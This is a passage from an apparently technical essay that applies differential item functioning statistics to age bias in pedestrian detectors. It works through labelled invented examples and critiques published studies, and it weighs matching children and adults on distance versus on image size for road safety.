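Li and colleagues also sorted the images by contrast. The average age gap was 18.3 points at low contrast, 21.1 at medium and 18.1 at high. However, they measured contrast over the whole image, so a bright sky above a dark street can give an image high contrast even if a child in a grey coat hardly stands out from the wall behind.

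### Three made-up detectors with the same raw symptom

Suppose we knew everyone's box height. In this invented example, 10,000 adults and 1,000 children fall into three height bands. Within each band, three detectors all find the same share of adults, so they differ only in how often they find children. The first finds children as often as adults of the same height. The second has half the odds of finding a child as an adult in the same band. The third's detection rate changes less steeply with height for children than for adults.

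| Box height | Adults / children | Adults found | Children found: equal rates | Children found: constant penalty | Children found: flatter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,000 / 600 | 60% | 60% | 43% | 60% |
| Medium | 4,000 / 300 | 90% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| Large | 4,000 / 100 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

All three detectors miss 12.8% of adults. Here is what an analyst would find before and after matching on height:

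| | Equal rates | Constant penalty | Flatter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children missed | 27.2% | 40.1% | 31.0% |
| Raw odds ratio | 2.55 | 4.57 | 3.06 |
| Raw value on the MH D-DIF scale | −2.20 | −3.57 | −2.63 |
| Common odds ratio after matching | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| MH D-DIF after matching | 0 | −1.63 | −0.55 |

Before matching, all three detectors would fall into class C, the class for large DIF, even though one of them has no DIF. That detector misses children more than twice as often as adults only because 60% of the children have small boxes, compared with 20% of the adults. After matching, it is no longer in class C, while the detector with the constant penalty correctly stays there.

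The matched result for the detector with the flatter response is misleading. Its MH D-DIF of −0.55 falls into class A (negligible), but the detector misses 10% of children and 2% of adults among pedestrians with large boxes, who are generally the closest to the car.

The common odds ratio hides this because it is a weighted average. The odds ratios in the three bands are 1, 2.25 and 5.4, but the band of small boxes, where the detector has no DIF, gets 82% of the weight because it has most of the children and misses. With this many people, the Mantel-Haenszel test is still significant (χ² is about 8.9), so an analyst would report a real but trivial difference.

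Logistic regression with an interaction term would reveal the pattern. The log-odds of detection rise by about 1.7 per band for adults and 0.9 for children, so the interaction coefficient, β₃, is about −0.8 per band. The third account of the child-adult gap is a claim about β₃, so testing it requires examining that coefficient rather than the pooled odds ratio.

*Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* simulated 384 conditions and found that logistic regression was as powerful at detecting non-uniform DIF as the simultaneous item bias procedure. Even apart from non-uniform DIF, a rating below class C is weak reassurance, because Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples.

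### How many children a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect. In these comparisons, it depends almost entirely on the number of children. If the made-up example had only 68 children, as EuroCity-Night does, doubling the number of adults from 10,000 would reduce the standard error of the log of the common odds ratio by less than 1%, while doubling the number of children would reduce it by almost 30%.

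With 68 children in the same proportions as before, about 41 would have small boxes, 20 medium and 7 large. A rough calculation gives a power of about 70% for the constant penalty and about 40% for the flatter response. Large boxes are the main difficulty because a detector that misses 10% of children with large boxes has a 48% chance of finding all seven, in which case the data would show no penalty in that band.

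With 591 children in the same proportions, the interaction in the example would be nearly five standard errors from zero, and the test would almost certainly detect it. The full data of Li and colleagues are therefore large enough to reveal an effect of this size if enough of the children have large boxes. The groups are unusually unbalanced, even compared with those in large exams. Calderón, Rodríguez and Cervantes, in *Differential item functioning analysis in large scale assessments*, studied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure at group ratios of up to 1 to 25, whereas the ratio of children to adults is 1 to 33 in the full data and 1 to 61 in EuroCity-Night.

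Some of the published comparisons are hard to interpret because they involve so few children. Li and colleagues report that the average age gap grew from 22.45 percentage points by day to 25.48 at night, but those 3 points correspond to about two of the 71 children in the night data. Faster R-CNN missed 24 of the 71 (34%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 45%. Its odds ratio was lower at night than by day, so the direction of the change depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as an odds ratio.

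The average age gap was nearly the same in dry weather (21.3 points) and in rain (21.6). Three of the four specialised detectors had a significant gap in dry weather but not in rain, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. But PRNet's gap stopped being significant even though it grew from 20.4 to 21.7 points. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only 20 of them, too few for the test to detect a gap of this size reliably.

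Anyone could now carry out the missing matched analysis, because Li and colleagues have released their labels and code, and Brandão's labels are available on a page called *Pedestrian detection bias*. A researcher would rerun the detectors, record the box height and outcome for each pedestrian, and fit the logistic regression with its interaction term. Brandão's 41 or so children are too few for this. The 591 children should be enough to test the age gap over all the images, but not separately at night or in rain. Khoshkdahan and colleagues later controlled for box height in this way, but to compare people in different postures.

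## Resizing the input image: does the detector draw less from a child's picture?

To test whether small size causes the age gap, a researcher can match children with adults of the same size, or change everyone's size and see whether the gap changes. In *Age Should Not Matter*, Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2022) used the second method, giving a detector the same photographs at three resolutions. Each child kept the same posture, clothes and background while the number of pixels changed.

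### The same children at three sizes

The photographs came from the INRIA Person Dataset, which Brandão had used. Kogure and colleagues drew new boxes and counted everyone up to the age of 14 as a child. This gave them 902 images with 2,993 boxes, 2,672 for adults and 321 for children.

The detector was SSD, a neural network designed to find objects of many kinds in a single pass (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, *SSD*, 2015). SSD first resizes every image to a fixed square, by default 300 by 300 pixels. Kogure and colleagues also tried squares of 150 and 600 pixels. For this experiment they trained it on equal numbers of child and adult boxes, so that a shortage of children could not explain the result. They did three runs that differed in the batch size used in initial training, meaning the number of images the network processes before each adjustment.

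| Batch size | Adults missed at 150 / 300 / 600 pixels | Children missed at 150 / 300 / 600 pixels | Number of children missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.9% / 14.1% / 14.4% | 17.3% / 15.4% / 15.4% | 9 / 8 / 8 |
| 128 | 15.2% / 14.6% / 13.9% | 21.2% / 17.3% / 15.4% | 11 / 9 / 8 |
| 256 | 14.1% / 14.7% / 13.4% | 21.2% / 17.3% / 15.4% | 11 / 9 / 8 |

The last column is a reconstruction. Every miss rate the paper gives for children corresponds to a whole number out of 52, so the test photographs almost certainly included 52 children.

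Kogure and colleagues conclude that the difference in box sizes is a major cause of the age gap. The direction of the results fits this, since children gained more than adults from larger images in all three runs. But the effect consists of only one to three children. Even if the only change in a run was that three missed children were now found, a result that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. The three runs also add little to each other because they used the same 52 children. At 600 pixels, the 95% confidence interval for the children's miss rate runs from about 8% to 28%, which is consistent with no gap or with a rate twice that of adults.

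### How a network loses small figures

There are good reasons to expect size to matter, whatever the results for these 52 children. Suppose a photograph is 640 pixels wide and 480 high. A child in it has a box 48 pixels high and 20 wide, and an adult next to the child has a box 72 high and 30 wide. When SSD resizes the photograph to 300 by 300, the child's box shrinks to about 30 by 9 pixels and the adult's to about 45 by 14. Both boxes also become narrower for their height, because the photograph was wider than it was high. *DSSD* (2017), which describes a later version of SSD, notes that this squeezing is why most boxes in its training data are tall.

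The network then computes a series of feature maps, which are grids whose cells each summarise a patch of the image. In the finest map that SSD uses for detection, a cell covers about 8 by 8 pixels, so the child is about four cells high and one wide. In the next map the cells are twice as wide and high, so the child is less than two cells high, and the network cannot recover the detail it has averaged away.

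SSD uses fine maps to look for small objects and coarse ones to look for large objects. This helps, but Nikouei, Baroutian and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Small Object Detection*, that the fine maps come from early layers, which locate objects well but carry little information about what they are. The later, coarser maps carry more of that information but locate objects less precisely. SSD lacks the standard remedy, the feature pyramid, which passes information from the coarse maps back down to the fine ones. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*.

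Small figures are also at a disadvantage during training. SSD starts from a fixed set of default boxes of various sizes and shapes, and learns to adjust them to fit the objects. A default box counts as a training example of a person if it overlaps that person's labelled box by more than 50%. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used on one of their benchmarks, the smallest upright default box is about 42 pixels high and 21 wide. The overlap is 64% when this box is centred on the adult in our photograph but only 31% when it is centred on the child, and no other default box overlaps the child's labelled box more. SSD always matches each object to its best default box, regardless of overlap, so the child still supplies one example. Some other detectors don't do this, and *Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing* (2025) shows how their matching rules can exclude small objects completely.

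A larger input image would not change these overlaps, because SSD sets the size of its default boxes as a fraction of the image. If Kogure and colleagues kept that design, their experiment varied how much detail reached the network but did not change the matching problem.

Together, these losses have a large effect. Detection researchers usually report average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it produces false positives. With 300-pixel input, Liu and colleagues reported scores of 5.3 out of 100 for small objects and 39.6 for large ones. With 512-pixel input, the scores were 9.0 and 41.9.

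Newer detectors are much better but still have this weakness. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection*, tested several on driving scenes, and even the best scored 21.4 for extremely small objects against 55.0 for objects of normal size. Many current detectors discard the finest feature map to save computation. Restoring an improved version of it raised that detector's score by 1.7 points for extremely small objects but only 0.2 for normal-sized ones.

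Enlarging the input alone is less reliable. On aerial images, Wang and colleagues gained only 0.3 points by raising one detector's input size from 800 to 864 pixels. In *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026), an insect detector's score rose from 37.9 to 40.5 when the input grew from 1,120 to 1,344 pixels, then fell to 39.5 after further training at 1,536 pixels. A larger network does not make up for missing detail, though. In *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation*, Sapkota and Karkee (2026) trained networks of five sizes on orchard images at 640 and 960 pixels. Their most accurate model was the second-smallest version of one network, at 960 pixels.

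Another approach is to magnify only the distant part of the scene. Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Telescope*, a detector for trucks that scored 32.6 for objects more than 250 metres away, compared with 18.5 for the best earlier method. Most of that improvement came from other changes. The magnification itself raised the score by about 3 points beyond 250 metres and lowered it by 8 points within 50 metres, where a pedestrian is in the most immediate danger.

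### The losses that only children suffer

Resizing, coarse feature maps and box matching would affect a distant adult as much as a nearby child whose bounding box is the same size and shape, so they add to impact but not to DIF.

The shortage of children in training data, however, could cause DIF. In a random sample of 5,000 boxes from one of the datasets that Kogure and colleagues used for initial training, 2,687 contained an adult and 169 contained a child. Shrinking existing images is a common way to create more small training examples, and Liu and colleagues found that it raised SSD's average precision by 2 to 3 points. But a shrunken adult still has an adult's proportions and posture, so this helps with small figures in general rather than specifically with children.

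Kogure and colleagues tested the effect of the shortage of children in the training data by adding mirror images of them. At the default 300 pixels, the adults' miss rate fell by 1.2 to 2.4 points over three runs. The children's miss rate did not change in two of the runs, and in the third it fell from 17.3% to 15.4%, a difference of one child. They infer that the shortage is not directly relevant to the gap.

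This doesn't follow. A mirrored image shows the same child in the same pose, and SSD's standard training procedure already mirrors images at random half the time. The copies therefore trained the network more on the same children but added hardly any variety. Of the 902 images, 870 contain adults and 151 contain children, so 119 must contain both. If Kogure and colleagues mirrored whole images, about four in five of the copies made to add children also added adults, which could explain why adults benefited.

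Other results suggest that the shortage of children in the training data might matter. With 300-pixel input, the age gap averaged 5.1 points over three runs when the detector was trained on the full data, and 2.2 points when it was trained on equal numbers of children and adults. This reduction is about as large as the one from increasing the input from 150 to 300 pixels, and just as fragile. It comes from detecting two more children in one run, one more in another and no more in the third, along with slightly worse detection of adults.

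Kogure and colleagues also checked whether children and adults differ in appearance to the detector. They plotted the image features of both groups using t-SNE, which turns long lists of numbers into points on a flat plot while trying to keep similar items close together. The two groups did not form separate clusters, and they took this as evidence that children do not look different to the detector. But a detector that learns one category, "person", is trained to separate people from the background, not children from adults, and the plot doesn't show whether it does this equally well for both groups.

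### Loadings and intercepts

The question of whether a detector draws less from a child's picture has a precise form in factor analysis, which models observed scores as the product of unobserved traits. Instead of recording only whether the detector found a pedestrian, we can use its confidence score:

s = τ + λθ + ε

Here s is the score, θ is the visual signal and ε is random error. The intercept τ is the expected score when the signal is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises per unit of signal. Confidence scores usually have an upper limit, so a straight line is only an approximation.

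Analysts compare the groups in three steps, which *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* sets out:

1. *Configural invariance* means that the scores reflect the same traits in both groups. It would fail if scores for adults depended only on their own visual signal, while scores for children also depended on whether an adult was standing beside them.
2. *Metric invariance* means that λ is the same in both groups, so an extra unit of signal raises a child's score as much as an adult's.
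3. *Scalar invariance* means that τ is the same as well, so a child and an adult with equal signal get the same score on average.

*Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* explains that unequal loadings correspond to non-uniform DIF and unequal intercepts to uniform DIF. The third account of the age gap is that the detector responds less steeply to children, which would mean that the loading, λ, is smaller for children.

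Suppose the signal θ runs from 0 to 1 and adults' scores follow 0.2 + 0.6θ on average. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, a typical adult needs a signal of 0.5 to be detected. If children had the same loading as adults but an intercept of 0.05, a typical child would need 0.75. If they had the same intercept as adults but a loading of 0.3, a typical child would need 1.0, the strongest signal possible.

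The factor model leads back to the item model. Let c be the confidence threshold and suppose that the error follows a logistic distribution with spread σ. Then

log-odds of detection = (λ/σ)θ + (τ − c)/σ

so the discrimination a is λ/σ, and d is (τ − c)/σ. If we record only hits and misses, a lower intercept for children looks exactly like a stricter threshold for children. That is why, as *Scale length does matter* describes, analysts of categorical answers compare thresholds instead of intercepts.

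The formula also implies that the curve can be flatter for children either because λ is smaller or because σ is larger. If children's scores vary more at a given signal, perhaps because their postures vary more, their detection rate will rise less steeply even though the detector draws as much from their pictures as from adults'. Hits and misses alone can't distinguish the two causes, but the confidence scores could, if an outside measure such as box height were used as a proxy for the signal.

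### When a smaller share of the signal looks like a constant penalty

The phrase "draws less from a child's picture" suggests a difference in slope, but it can also produce a constant gap. Suppose that a detector uses only a fraction k of the signal in a child's picture. If the log-odds of detection rise in a straight line with signal,

adults: aθ + d

children: akθ + d

and the gap between them, a(k − 1)θ, grows with the signal. This is non-uniform DIF. But if the log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the signal,

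adults: a ln(θ) + d

children: a ln(kθ) + d = a ln(θ) + d + a ln(k)

and the gap is a ln(k) at every level. This is uniform DIF, although the detector wastes the same share of the signal as before. In terms of the model that Wallin and Huang use, the defect appears in γ in the first case and in δ in the second.

Here are two invented detectors that both use half of a child's signal, with box height as the measure of signal. The figures are log-odds of detection:

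| Box height | Straight line in height: adults / children | Gap | Straight line in log height: adults / children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 0.5 / −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 / −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 pixels | 2.0 / 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 / 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 200 pixels | 5.0 / 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 / 2.0 | 1.5 |

In both cases a child needs a box twice as high as an adult's to have the same chance of detection. Using log heights would not change any gap in the table, since the same people would still be matched. However, a logistic regression on raw pixel heights could produce a false interaction for the second detector, because its log-odds follow a curve on that scale. An analyst should therefore fit the regression once with height and once with log height, and check which describes the adults better before interpreting the interaction.

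Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale of the outcome. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that if the lines for two groups do not cross, some order-preserving change of the outcome's scale can remove the interaction. This is a particular problem for confidence scores because their scale is largely arbitrary. If every child gets half the score of an adult with equal signal, the gap in scores grows with the signal, but the gap in the logarithms of the scores is constant. An engineer could replace the scores and the threshold with their logarithms without changing any detections. If the lines cross, no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about interactions between genes and environment.

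The labels "uniform" and "non-uniform" describe the pattern of a gap on a chosen scale, but the label alone does not identify the defect behind the gap. A more useful measure for road safety is how much larger a child's image must be for the detector to find the child as reliably as it finds an adult.

### Small figures or children?

On balance, the resizing experiment favours "small figures are hard", but only weakly. A shrinking gap in percentage points is poor evidence, because all three accounts predict it. Take the three made-up detectors from the previous section. Suppose that doubling the input size moves everyone with a small box into the medium band and everyone with a medium box into the large band, while people with large boxes keep the same detection rate:

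| Detector | Age gap before / after doubling | Raw odds ratio before / after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 14.4 / 3.2 points | 2.55 / 1.95 |
| Constant penalty | 27.3 / 8.9 points | 4.57 / 3.82 |
| Flatter response | 18.2 / 12.4 points | 3.06 / 5.10 |

The percentage-point gap shrinks for every detector. The odds ratio falls for the first two but rises for the third, where children benefit less from the extra pixels.

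In the experiment by Kogure and colleagues, the odds ratio fell in all three runs as the input grew from 150 to 600 pixels (1.2 to 1.1, 1.5 to 1.1 and 1.6 to 1.2). This counts against a flatter response as the main cause of the gap. But if the detector had missed three more of the 52 children at 600 pixels, the odds ratio would have risen in all three runs. A constant penalty remains possible, because it would also make the odds ratio fall, as equal rates would.

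Another complication is that changing SSD's input size alters the size of the network's feature maps, and possibly its learned weights, as well as the pedestrians' signal. Enlarging a photograph beyond its original resolution also spreads the people in it over more cells of the feature maps without adding any information about them.

The results may not carry over to street scenes either. Even at 150 pixels, the gap in these runs was between 2 and 7 points, compared with the 20 points that Li and colleagues found in images from vehicles. Pedestrians can also be very small in images taken from a moving car. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a dataset for testing emergency braking, calculates that a detector would have to recognise a 1-metre-tall child who is only 16.5 or 23.3 pixels high in the image, depending on the infrared sensor.

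A better test could use the same photographs. A researcher could record each person's original box height and whether the detector found them at each input size, then compare children at 600 pixels with adults of the same original height at 300. If the detector uses half of a child's signal, it should find the two groups about equally often. If it treats children like any other small figures, it should find the children more often. To be informative, the test would need several hundred children and photographs with enough resolution that a 600-pixel copy contains more detail than a 300-pixel one.

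## Simulated children in fog: matching on distance or on size in the image

In a driving simulator, a researcher can replace an adult with a child at the same spot, in the same light and weather, and record the scene again. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) used a simulator to test how body size, gender and skin tone affect detection in fog. The results look different depending on whether we compare children with adults at the same distance or with adults who appear the same size in the image. Anyone who runs a DIF analysis of a pedestrian detector has to choose between these comparisons.

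### One kind of pedestrian per town

Pathiraja and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source simulator for research on self-driving cars. A simulated car drove itself around a town and took a picture every five seconds, which gave about 1,000 images per run. All the pedestrians in a run were copies of one figure. The researchers used ten figures, with three in each gender and body-size group, and chose figures in similar clothes to make the comparison fair. The small figures were children. The researchers set the fog to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its maximum.

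The detector was DETR, a neural network from 2020 that can use information from the whole image when processing any part of it. It was trained on ordinary photographs containing 262,465 labelled people.

Because each run uses only one figure, researchers can also compare false positives between a town of children and a town of adults. The labels came from the simulator, which records which pixels belong to pedestrians, so no annotator had to guess anyone's age. However, a child completely hidden behind a parked car gets no label, while a taller adult whose head shows above the same car does. Only the adult can then count as a miss, which makes the results for children look slightly better than they should.

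DETR did worse on the small figures at every fog level, while gender and skin tone made little difference. The simulations covered fog, cloud and rain but not night, so they did not test for the gender gap that Li and colleagues found at night.

### Reading the disparity table

Pathiraja and colleagues measured recall, the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds, and averaged it over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. Here are the largest gaps in this average, in percentage points:

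| Fog | Largest gap between genders | Largest gap between body sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.71 | 9.45 |
| 25% | 2.73 | 7.85 |
| 50% | 2.42 | 5.14 |
| 75% | 1.43 | 3.24 |
| 100% | 2.27 | 4.95 |

The gap of 9.45 is almost certainly between two individual figures, not between children and adults as groups. There are only two gender groups, so comparing group averages would give a single gender gap, but the paper reports a smallest gap of 0.02 points and a largest of 4.71 in clear air. The largest gaps for gender and body size are also not quite comparable, because they are drawn from different numbers of pairs. Three men and three women make 9 pairs, while three body sizes with three figures each make 27 pairs from different groups. The largest of 27 gaps will tend to exceed the largest of 9 even if body size has no effect.

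The gaps mostly shrink as the fog thickens, although they grow again at 100%. Pathiraja and colleagues conclude that fog reduces the disparity. However, average recall was only about 4% to 12%, and lowering it further limits how large the gap can be. If recall were 12% for adults and 3% for children in clear air, and fog halved both, the gap would fall from 9 percentage points to 4.5, but the odds ratio would fall only from 4.4 to 4.2.

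Recall was this low partly because the overlap requirements are strict, especially for small boxes. A sideways error of one pixel leaves an overlap of 95.1% for a box 40 pixels wide but only 90.5% for one 20 pixels wide, so at the 95% requirement the pedestrian in the narrower box counts as missed. Small figures' disadvantage in this measure may therefore come partly from slightly misplaced boxes rather than from children DETR failed to detect.

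The number of figures limits the result more than the number of images. A thousand images of one child figure show how DETR handles that figure, but they provide little evidence about other children. If all three child figures did worse than all three figures in one adult group, a random split of the six figures into three and three would produce the same pattern one time in 20. With six adult figures, it would happen one time in 84. The gender results show how much individual figures can differ, since one man and one woman were almost 5 points apart in clear air although the two groups performed about equally.

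### When "closer" means larger

Pathiraja and colleagues then divided the pedestrians into "closer", "midway" and "farther" and found no difference in detection between body sizes among the closer ones. If this holds, a child near the car is as easy to detect as an adult near it, but there are two problems with that interpretation.

This comparison uses the detector's average confidence in the pedestrians it found. Suppose it finds nine adults out of ten and five children out of ten, all with a confidence of 0.9. The average confidence is the same for both groups, even though the detector missed far more of the children. In this experiment, higher recall also did not come with higher confidence, since DETR found the larger figures more reliably but with relatively low confidence.

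The other problem is that the paper defines "closer" only by the area of the box, following the size classes of the photo collection on which DETR was trained. A box is large if it covers more than 96 by 96 pixels. If a pedestrian's box is 40% as wide as it is high, it has to be about 152 pixels high to count as large. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult reaches that height at 22 metres and a 1.2-metre child at 16 metres, so at 20 metres the adult would be "closer" and the child "midway".

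The paper makes both comparisons. The overall results compare children and adults at roughly the same distances, because only the pedestrian figures changed between runs, while the town and the random settings stayed the same. The results for "closer" pedestrians compare people of similar size in the image, so the children are nearer to the car.

### The same place or the same picture

The formula from the first section, h ≈ Hf/d, shows how far apart the two comparisons are. We keep the focal length of 2,000 pixels and put the child 30 metres from the camera:

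| | Child of 1.2 m | Adult of 1.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on distance | 30 m away, 80 pixels high | 30 m away, 113 pixels high |
| Matched on box height | 30 m away, 80 pixels high | 42.5 m away, 80 pixels high |

At any distance, an adult with the same box height as the child stands 1.42 times as far away, because 1.7/1.2 is 1.42. Distance and box height together determine body height (H ≈ hd/f), so an analyst cannot match a child with a taller adult on both at once.

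Matching on distance asks whether a child is as safe as an adult in the same place. Matching on box height asks whether the detector treats equal images equally. A detector can do well on one question and badly on the other. Suppose that

log-odds of detection = a ln(h) + b + δ

where δ is zero for adults and, for children, is whatever penalty remains at equal box height. At equal distance, the gap between children and adults is then

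a ln(1.2/1.7) + δ ≈ −0.35a + δ

and at equal box height it is just δ. Here are two invented detectors, both with a equal to 4 and a 50% chance of finding an adult who is 50 pixels high. One has no penalty for children and the other halves their odds of detection:

| | Adult found | Child found: no penalty | Child found: odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 30 metres | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| Both 80 pixels high | 87% | 87% | 77% |

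The detection rates for the child are the same in both rows, because only the adult has moved. On the ETS scale, the detector with no penalty would score −3.3 when matched on distance, more than twice the threshold for large DIF, and 0 when matched on box height. The other detector would score −4.9 when matched on distance and −1.6 when matched on box height.

The size term, −0.35a, is the same at every distance, so an analyst who matched on distance would find apparent uniform DIF even in a detector that responds only to pixels. Analyzing the same data twice, matching once on distance and once on size in the image, would show how much of the gap comes from size if the log-odds follow this formula.

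### From age to detection

The reason the two analyses disagree is that box height is a step on the way from age to detection:

age → body height → box height → detection

Distance also affects box height. Age can affect detection in ways other than through box height, since children differ from adults in proportions, posture and clothing, and are rarer in training images.

The total effect of age is its influence along all of these routes together. A direct effect is what remains when we hold one of the middle steps constant. If we compare only people whose boxes are 80 pixels high, shortness can no longer make a child harder to detect, because the adult stands farther away and is equally tall in the image. The comparison then shows only the effect that doesn't pass through box height, so a result of zero would not mean that age has no effect on detection.

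In a simulator, the total effect is easy to define as the effect of changing the figure without moving it. On real streets, age may also affect where people are. If children more often walk on the far side of the pavement, holding a parent's hand, matching on distance would remove that part of the effect too. Only the raw gap includes it, but the raw gap also includes any accidental differences between the places where the photographers met children and adults.

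Holding a middle step such as box height constant can also introduce a new difference between the groups. At equal box height the adult is farther away, and in fog contrast fades roughly exponentially with distance. If contrast falls by about 3% per metre, the child at 30 metres keeps 41% of the contrast with the background, while the adult at 42.5 metres keeps 28%. The detector therefore gets a clearer picture of the child, which could hide a real penalty against children. So even if Pathiraja and colleagues had counted misses among the closer pedestrians and found no gap, fog could have hidden one.

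Matching on contrast as well would not help in uniform fog, since it would again require equal distance. But in a simulator, a researcher could put the adult at 42.5 metres in fog about 70% as dense, so that both figures are the same height in the image and have lost the same share of their contrast. A researcher could also enlarge the child figure to 1.7 metres, keeping its proportions, and place it next to the adult. The two would then match on distance, box height and fog, and any remaining gap would have to come from something other than size. This would not be easy in CARLA, whose catalogue of 50 pedestrians Pathiraja and colleagues found hard to customise.

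### Other simulated pedestrians

*Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations* (2021) reports an earlier CARLA experiment that included more children and held distance fixed. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila placed 20 adult and 6 child figures one at a time on the same spot, 12 metres ahead of the car, and turned each to face several directions. They tested a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category instead of drawing boxes, and scored it by how well the pixels it labelled as pedestrian overlapped the true pedestrian pixels. They had trained the network on images from the same simulator, so they could check how often it had seen each figure.

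One child figure appeared in the training data about as often as an adult figure with one of the best scores, but the network did worse on the child. This suggests that a shortage of training images isn't the whole explanation, at least for that figure. In a night-time version of the test, which was unlike anything in the training data, scores fell for every figure, and the overlap for the children was consistently below 5%.

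Gannamaneni and colleagues attribute most of the difference to physical size rather than age. This is a reasonable guess, because CARLA's children are about half as tall as its adults, but they can't confirm it with an experiment that places everyone at 12 metres. They would also need scores for the adults at about 24 metres, where an adult looks as tall as a child does at 12.

A follow-up paper, *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023), took 24,424 views of simulated pedestrians and paired views of different figures that were similar in distance, visible share of the body, number of pixels, box area and horizontal position. Before matching, the two weakest figures scored 0.16 to 0.20 below the four strongest on an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. After matching, one of the two was within about 0.05 of all four, while the other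 was still 0.22 to 0.24 below them.

In educational testing terms, the first figure's low score was mostly impact, while the second's looks like DIF. Gannamaneni and colleagues expect more training images to help with the second figure but do little for the first. They identified the figures by number rather than by age, so this is not a result about children. They also left out pedestrians that the network missed entirely. They could match on distance and size together only because they accepted approximate pairs.

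More recent CARLA projects have had other aims. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) recreates three emergency-braking scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, to measure how much roadside sensors can help. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) includes clips of a child running away from a guardian and of a child hidden from the car, but it tests whether software recognises unusual events. Repeating the fog experiment with a current detector and a few dozen child figures would be more informative than adding another thousand images of the same three children.

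### Is size an excuse?

The case for matching on box height is that size in the image affects detection the way ability affects an exam score, since no detector can recover detail that the camera didn't record. If a detector finds an 80-pixel child as often as an 80-pixel adult, training on more pictures of children is unlikely to help, and the engineers should look at the camera or at how the network handles small figures in general.

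*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) takes a related approach by removing small pedestrians before searching for groups on which a model does badly. One stated reason is that size affects performance so strongly that it would mask all other effects. Age still appeared as a weakness in one of the three models tested, on images of railway scenes. However, the age labels came from another AI model, and in a check of 60 of those images, only 42% of the people labelled "young" were young. The study corrects for such errors, but the result is still a weak basis for a claim about children.

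The objection to matching on size in the image is that a child's height cannot be separated from being a child. A car's stopping distance depends on its speed, its brakes and the road, not on who is in front of it.

Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *LYNRED Mobility Dataset*, calculate that a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian at about 50 metres, if it brakes almost instantly. With one of their infrared sensors, a 1.75-metre adult at that distance is 28.8 pixels high, compared with 16.5 for the 1-metre child from the previous section. The adult would be 16.5 pixels high at 87.5 metres. Matching on box height would therefore compare a child the car must brake for immediately with an adult it could safely take another 1.35 seconds to detect.

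A car braking at about 7.7 metres per second squared stops from 100 km/h in 50 metres. Suppose its detector has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and finds everybody whose box is at least 60 pixels high and nobody whose box is smaller. This detector has no DIF when people are matched on size in the image. It detects the 1.7-metre adult at 57 metres, and the car stops with almost 7 metres to spare. It detects the 1.2-metre child at 40 metres, and the car hits the child at about 45 km/h.

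If the detector also needed 80 pixels for a child, it would find the child only at 30 metres, and the impact speed would be about 63 km/h. The two faults need different repairs. With a camera whose focal length is about 2,830 pixels, the detector without DIF would find the child at 57 metres, but the detector with DIF would do so only at 42.5 metres. Engineers could close the remaining gap by increasing the focal length further, or they could find out why the detector needs more pixels for a child.

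At city speeds, a child's size in the image matters much less. Under the same assumptions, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 12.5 metres to stop, and a half-second delay before braking adds another 7 metres. At 20 metres, the child's box is 120 pixels high, well above either limit. Children who step out from behind a parked car at that range are in danger mainly because they come into the camera's view late. A comparison at equal distance therefore has to use distances relevant to stopping, or large gaps among people too far away to matter may dominate the result.

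Analysts often use size in the image to decide which pedestrians matter, which disadvantages children. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) reports the view of Dollár and colleagues that boxes between 30 and 80 pixels high are the most important for driving. *Too Far to See?* (2017) gives the corresponding distances for a typical pedestrian as 20 to 60 metres. With Dollár and colleagues' camera, a 1.2-metre child's box is that high at 15 to 40 metres. A child at 50 metres would be only 24 pixels high and would be classed as "far", although a car at 100 km/h would already have to brake. Removing small figures because they are probably far away also excludes such children.

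To judge safety, children and adults should be compared at equal distance, around the stopping distance for the speeds at which the car will drive. Matching on box height is better for finding the cause of a gap, and it is the comparison that corresponds to a DIF analysis, since box height stands in for the visual signal. A developer who reports only the box-height comparison could truthfully describe a detector as free of age DIF even though a car using it would stop for adults and hit children.

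## Posture and occlusion among 194,909 pedestrians: what matching on size leaves over

Children and adults matched on box height may still differ in posture, clothing or how much of the body is visible, and a detector that responds to these differences can appear to have age DIF. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how strongly eight detectors respond to posture and occlusion. Their data contain no age or gender labels, so the study can't test the detectors for age or gender bias. But the size of the posture and occlusion effects limits how much of an age gap they could explain.

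### Automatic labels for legs, elbows and hidden joints

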